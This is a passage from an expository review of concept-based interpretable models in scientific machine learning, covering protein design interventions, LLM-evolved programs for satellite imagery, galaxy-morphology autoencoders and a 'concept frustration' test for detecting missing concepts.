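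| Adjustable weights | With concepts | ESM2 | LBSTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 4.29 | – | 8.20 |
| 150 million | 3.20 | 4.84 | 2.97 |
| 650 million | 2.48 | 3.41 | – |
| 3 billion | 2.50 | 3.01 | – |

The concept-based model was better in four of the five comparisons, and LBSTER was slightly better at 150 million weights. The table shows that a model can use concepts without losing much accuracy. It does not show that concepts improve accuracy, because the models' training differed in some details. The researchers also used the same data to train two models that received the concept values as extra input. At 150 million weights, both had lower perplexity (2.62 and 2.74) than the concept-based model.

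Protein design allows a better test of interventions than image classification does. After a user changes a concept score, the model generates a new sequence, and software can measure whether the new protein has the requested property. In image classification, changing the "striped chest" score for a photograph leaves the bird itself unchanged.

Ismail and colleagues tested this on 14 physical properties. For each property, they took 10,000 sequences with especially low or high values and hid 5% of the letters, chosen by their estimated effect on the concept. They then set the concept higher or lower and let the model fill in the gaps. The property moved in the requested direction almost every time, compared with about half the time by chance. The average change was three times as large as in the models that received the concepts as input. When they changed two properties one after the other,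 both moved in the right direction 94% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Part of this lead comes from choosing the letters well. Hiding well-chosen letters had twice the effect of hiding random ones, and one of the two rival models had to use random letters. The other used the same kind of selection, so it is the fairer comparison.

The researchers also redesigned siltuximab, an antibody drug with a large water-repelling patch, which can make a protein less soluble. They lowered the value of the water-repulsion concept while allowing at most five changes to the sequence. Water repulsion shifted further in their designs than in those of every competing method except one, which was trained specifically for this property. The researchers computed these results from the sequences and did not make the redesigned antibodies in a laboratory.

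Specialists can also check the weights in the last layer against textbook biochemistry. For electric charge, the acidic amino acids had negative weights and the basic ones had positive weights. Histidine contributed more to positive charge at pH 6 than at pH 7, as chemists would expect. This is the clearest example in these fields of a model whose individual weights can be compared with accepted theory.

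To test whether the weights reveal faults, the researchers rescaled one concept, aromaticity (the share of amino acids with a certain kind of ring), so that the model could hardly learn it. The weights from that concept were all close to zero, which suggested that changing it would have no effect, and an intervention confirmed this. A person could quickly scan hundreds of concepts for this pattern. But the researchers knew which concept they had broken, and the method would miss a concept whose weights look sensible but whose score measures the wrong thing.

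### Satellite images

As in these examples, many properties useful for predicting population density are easy to name, such as roads and houses, but nobody knows how to combine them. *DiSciPLE* (Mall, Phoo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write short Python programs that do this. A program might find every highway and every residential building in a satellite image, compute the distances between them, and return a few such quantities. The prediction is a weighted sum of these quantities.

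The search for a good program imitates evolution:

1. The language model writes 100 programs from a description such as "population density", and the search scores each one on real data.
2. It picks pairs of programs, favouring the better ones, and the language model combines each pair into a new program. Sometimes it also makes a random change.
3. A critic measures the new program's errors separately for each type of land, such as farmland, and asks the language model to improve the weak spots.
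4. A simplifier deletes unused code and any quantity with less than 5% of the largest weight.

The researchers ran this for 15 generations. The programs are concept-based in the broad sense, since a vision-language model detects the named features and the rest of the computation is readable. They differ from an ordinary concept bottleneck in how they get from features to an answer, a step for which the baseline used only a weighted sum.

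The data contained at most 4,000 training observations. The population figures came from census surveys, an index of household wealth came from a public benchmark, and forest biomass came from a NASA instrument. For population and wealth, the training and ordinary test data came from the eastern two-thirds of the locations, and the data for a harder test came from the western third. For biomass, the training data came from Massachusetts and Maine, and the harder test data came from Washington State. The table gives the error in the training region, then the error elsewhere, in units that differ between columns.

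| Method | Population density (log scale) | Household wealth | Forest biomass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average | 0.67 / 0.67 | 1.61 / 1.59 | 42.2 / 74.2 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.83 / 0.80 | 1.23 / 1.26 | 26.3 / 44.2 |
| Small black box | 0.44 / 0.66 | 1.24 / 1.28 | 30.7 / 35.3 |
| Large black box | 0.40 / 0.45 | 1.17 / 1.34 | 21.2 / 35.4 |
| Evolved program | 0.26 / 0.38 | 1.08 / 1.13 | 24.8 / 31.1 |

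The evolved programs had the lowest error in every column except forest biomass in the training region, where the large black box did best. The black box lost that lead in Washington State. With so few training examples, a large network can learn details that hold only in one region more easily than a short program can.

The concept bottleneck might predict population density much better if it were fitted better. It did worse than always predicting the average, but a weighted sum can always match the average on its training data by setting every weight to zero. So it either overfitted or minimised a different error from the logarithmic one in the table. On household wealth, the same method beat the small black box and, outside the training region, the large one too.

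Mall and colleagues also compared the biomass program with a human expert, a PhD student who had the same information and about an hour and a half to work on the problem. The student's best program had errors of 37.7 and 53.2, compared with 24.8 and 31.1 for the evolved one, though Mall and colleagues note that an expert would normally spend days on such a task. On 34 other demographic indicators, such as age and education, the programs were only slightly better than the alternatives. None of the methods did much better than predicting the average, perhaps because satellite images contain little information about things like people's education.

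The researchers remove one operation at a time from a program and measure how much worse its predictions get, to see which operations it relies on. Highways and residential buildings mattered most for predicting population density. An expert can edit any line and run the program again, but the study did not measure the effect of such edits.

### Whether a model with known concepts can discover anything

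One argument against using concept-based models in science is that discovery means finding a property that nobody has named. A strict bottleneck model predicts only from the properties on its list, so it can at best confirm what its builders already suspected. A black box can use any pattern in the data, so it might reveal something new.

The argument's view of discovery is too narrow, because a discovery can be a new relation between known quantities. Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year, and astronomers knew both quantities long before Kepler. The biomass and population programs are modest examples of the same kind, since they combine familiar features in new formulas. An accurate black box, by contrast, may have captured a new regularity that no one can state.

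Still, some discoveries need a concept that is not on a fixed list, and an algorithm can propose candidates. *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on networks that analyse galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope. Astronomers usually sort galaxy shapes into categories using fixed sets of questions, such as those of the Galaxy Zoo project. The autoencoders found features that matched these categories and other interpretable features that the categories did not cover, while an older statistical technique mostly recovered the existing categories. The approach suits astronomy because billions of galaxies should include shapes too rare for people to have noticed.

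Another option is to offer a specialist several complete sets of concepts. Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, generate many concept bottleneck models that fit the data, discard the inaccurate ones, and pick a varied selection. Each new pick is the model that differs most from its nearest match among those already chosen. The specialist keeps whichever concepts make sense.

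The researchers tested the method on hospital records with 2,252 sets of measurements, such as heart rate and temperature. Each of the five concepts was whether a particular measurement had crossed a clinical danger threshold, and the label was whether at least two had. Given only the measurements and the labels, the method recovered four of the five concepts within 20 proposals and missed the one for blood pressure. The researchers had defined the concepts and the label, so the test shows that the method can recover a known answer. The test did not compare the method with a black box, and no doctor chose among the proposals.

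The other reply is to compare the concept-based model with a black box that uses the same images. If the black box predicts better, the list may be missing a concept, and the size of the gap would show how much is missing. A gap is a good reason to look for missing concepts, but it can have other causes. The concept detectors may be poor, the label predictor may be too simple, or the black box may be relying on information with no scientific value. In the x-ray tests of Yang and colleagues, the retrained black box led by seven points as long as the patient groups followed the training pattern, but much of the extra information it used was the patient's sex, age or hospital. A concept may also be missing when there is no gap, because leakage can bring it into the concept scores unnoticed.

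### A test for a missing concept

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific sign of a missing concept: the known concepts seem to contradict each other. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow whenever the other shrinks, but someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once. Adding a third concept, depth, resolves the apparent contradiction.

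The test looks for such contradictions inside a network. It compares three things trained on the same activations: a concept bottleneck model, which provides a direction for each known concept; a sparse autoencoder, which provides directions for unnamed features; and a black box, which shows which directions matter for the task. The similarity of two directions u and v is

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u^{\top} F v}{\sqrt{u^{\top} F u}\,\sqrt{v^{\top} F v}}, \qquad F = \text{average of } p(1-p)\, g g^{\top}.$$

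Here p is the black box's predicted probability for an input, and g is the direction in which a small change to the activations would change the prediction most. The average covers inputs for which the prediction is uncertain. F gives weight only to differences that affect the prediction. Without F, the formula would be the ordinary cosine of the angle between u and v.

Two known concepts q₁ and q₂ are "frustrated" by an unnamed feature d if

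$$\text{sign}\big(\text{sim}(q_1, q_2)\big) \neq \text{sign}\big(\text{sim}(q_1, d)\,\text{sim}(q_2, d)\big).$$

Suppose the task is to detect sarcastic headlines, and the known concepts, positive and negative sentiment, have a similarity of −0.5. If an unnamed feature has a similarity of 0.6 with each concept, the product of those two similarities is 0.36. This product is positive while the similarity between the concepts is negative, so the feature frustrates the pair with a strength of 0.36. The feature might represent emotional intensity, which rises with either kind of sentiment. A pair's score is the strength of the feature that frustrates it most.

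A formula shows when a missing concept of this kind hurts accuracy. In a simplified setting, where all quantities follow normal distributions and combine as weighted sums, the best possible accuracy from the known concepts is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan \sqrt{\frac{S}{U}}.$$

S is the information about the label that the known concepts provide, including anything they reveal about the missing one. U is the information they cannot provide, plus noise. A frustrating concept can reduce S, because what the known concepts reveal about it opposes their direct link to the label. If S falls from equal to U to a third of U, the best accuracy drops from 75% to 67%.

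In 600 simulated datasets, frustration made the concept bottleneck models less accurate. The black boxes did about as well with frustration as they did when the missing concept agreed with the known ones, so the task had not become harder. The score was also higher when frustration was present, but a version of the score based on ordinary cosines did not reliably detect it.

Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks. They detected sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines using the three sentiment concepts, and told gulls from terns in the CUB photographs using white upper parts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. For each task, they trained one model with the first two concepts and another with all three. The first two were more frustrated when the third was missing, but the difference was barely significant in both tasks (p = 0.0488), with ten rounds of training and testing for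 each.

This is closer to a test for missing concepts than the accuracy gap is, because it also identifies a particular feature that might be the missing concept. But the researchers already knew which concept they had left out, and had chosen it because it formed a contradiction with the others. A scientist with a new problem would have to judge whether a score is high without a complete model for comparison. An autoencoder with thousands of features will probably contain some that conflict with any given pair.

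The test can also fail to detect even an important missing concept, because no contradiction arises if that concept is unrelated to the known ones or agrees with them. In the biopsy example, where the concept list leaves out metastasis, a higher tumour grade and metastasis would probably both point towards stronger treatment, so the pattern might well show no frustration.

Even after a clear result, most of the scientific work remains. The test depends on which features the black box uses, so if a network relies on the make of the scanner, "scanner type" could look like the missing concept. Researchers still have to name the feature, confirm that a detector for it works on new data, and determine whether it reflects the disease or the scanner.
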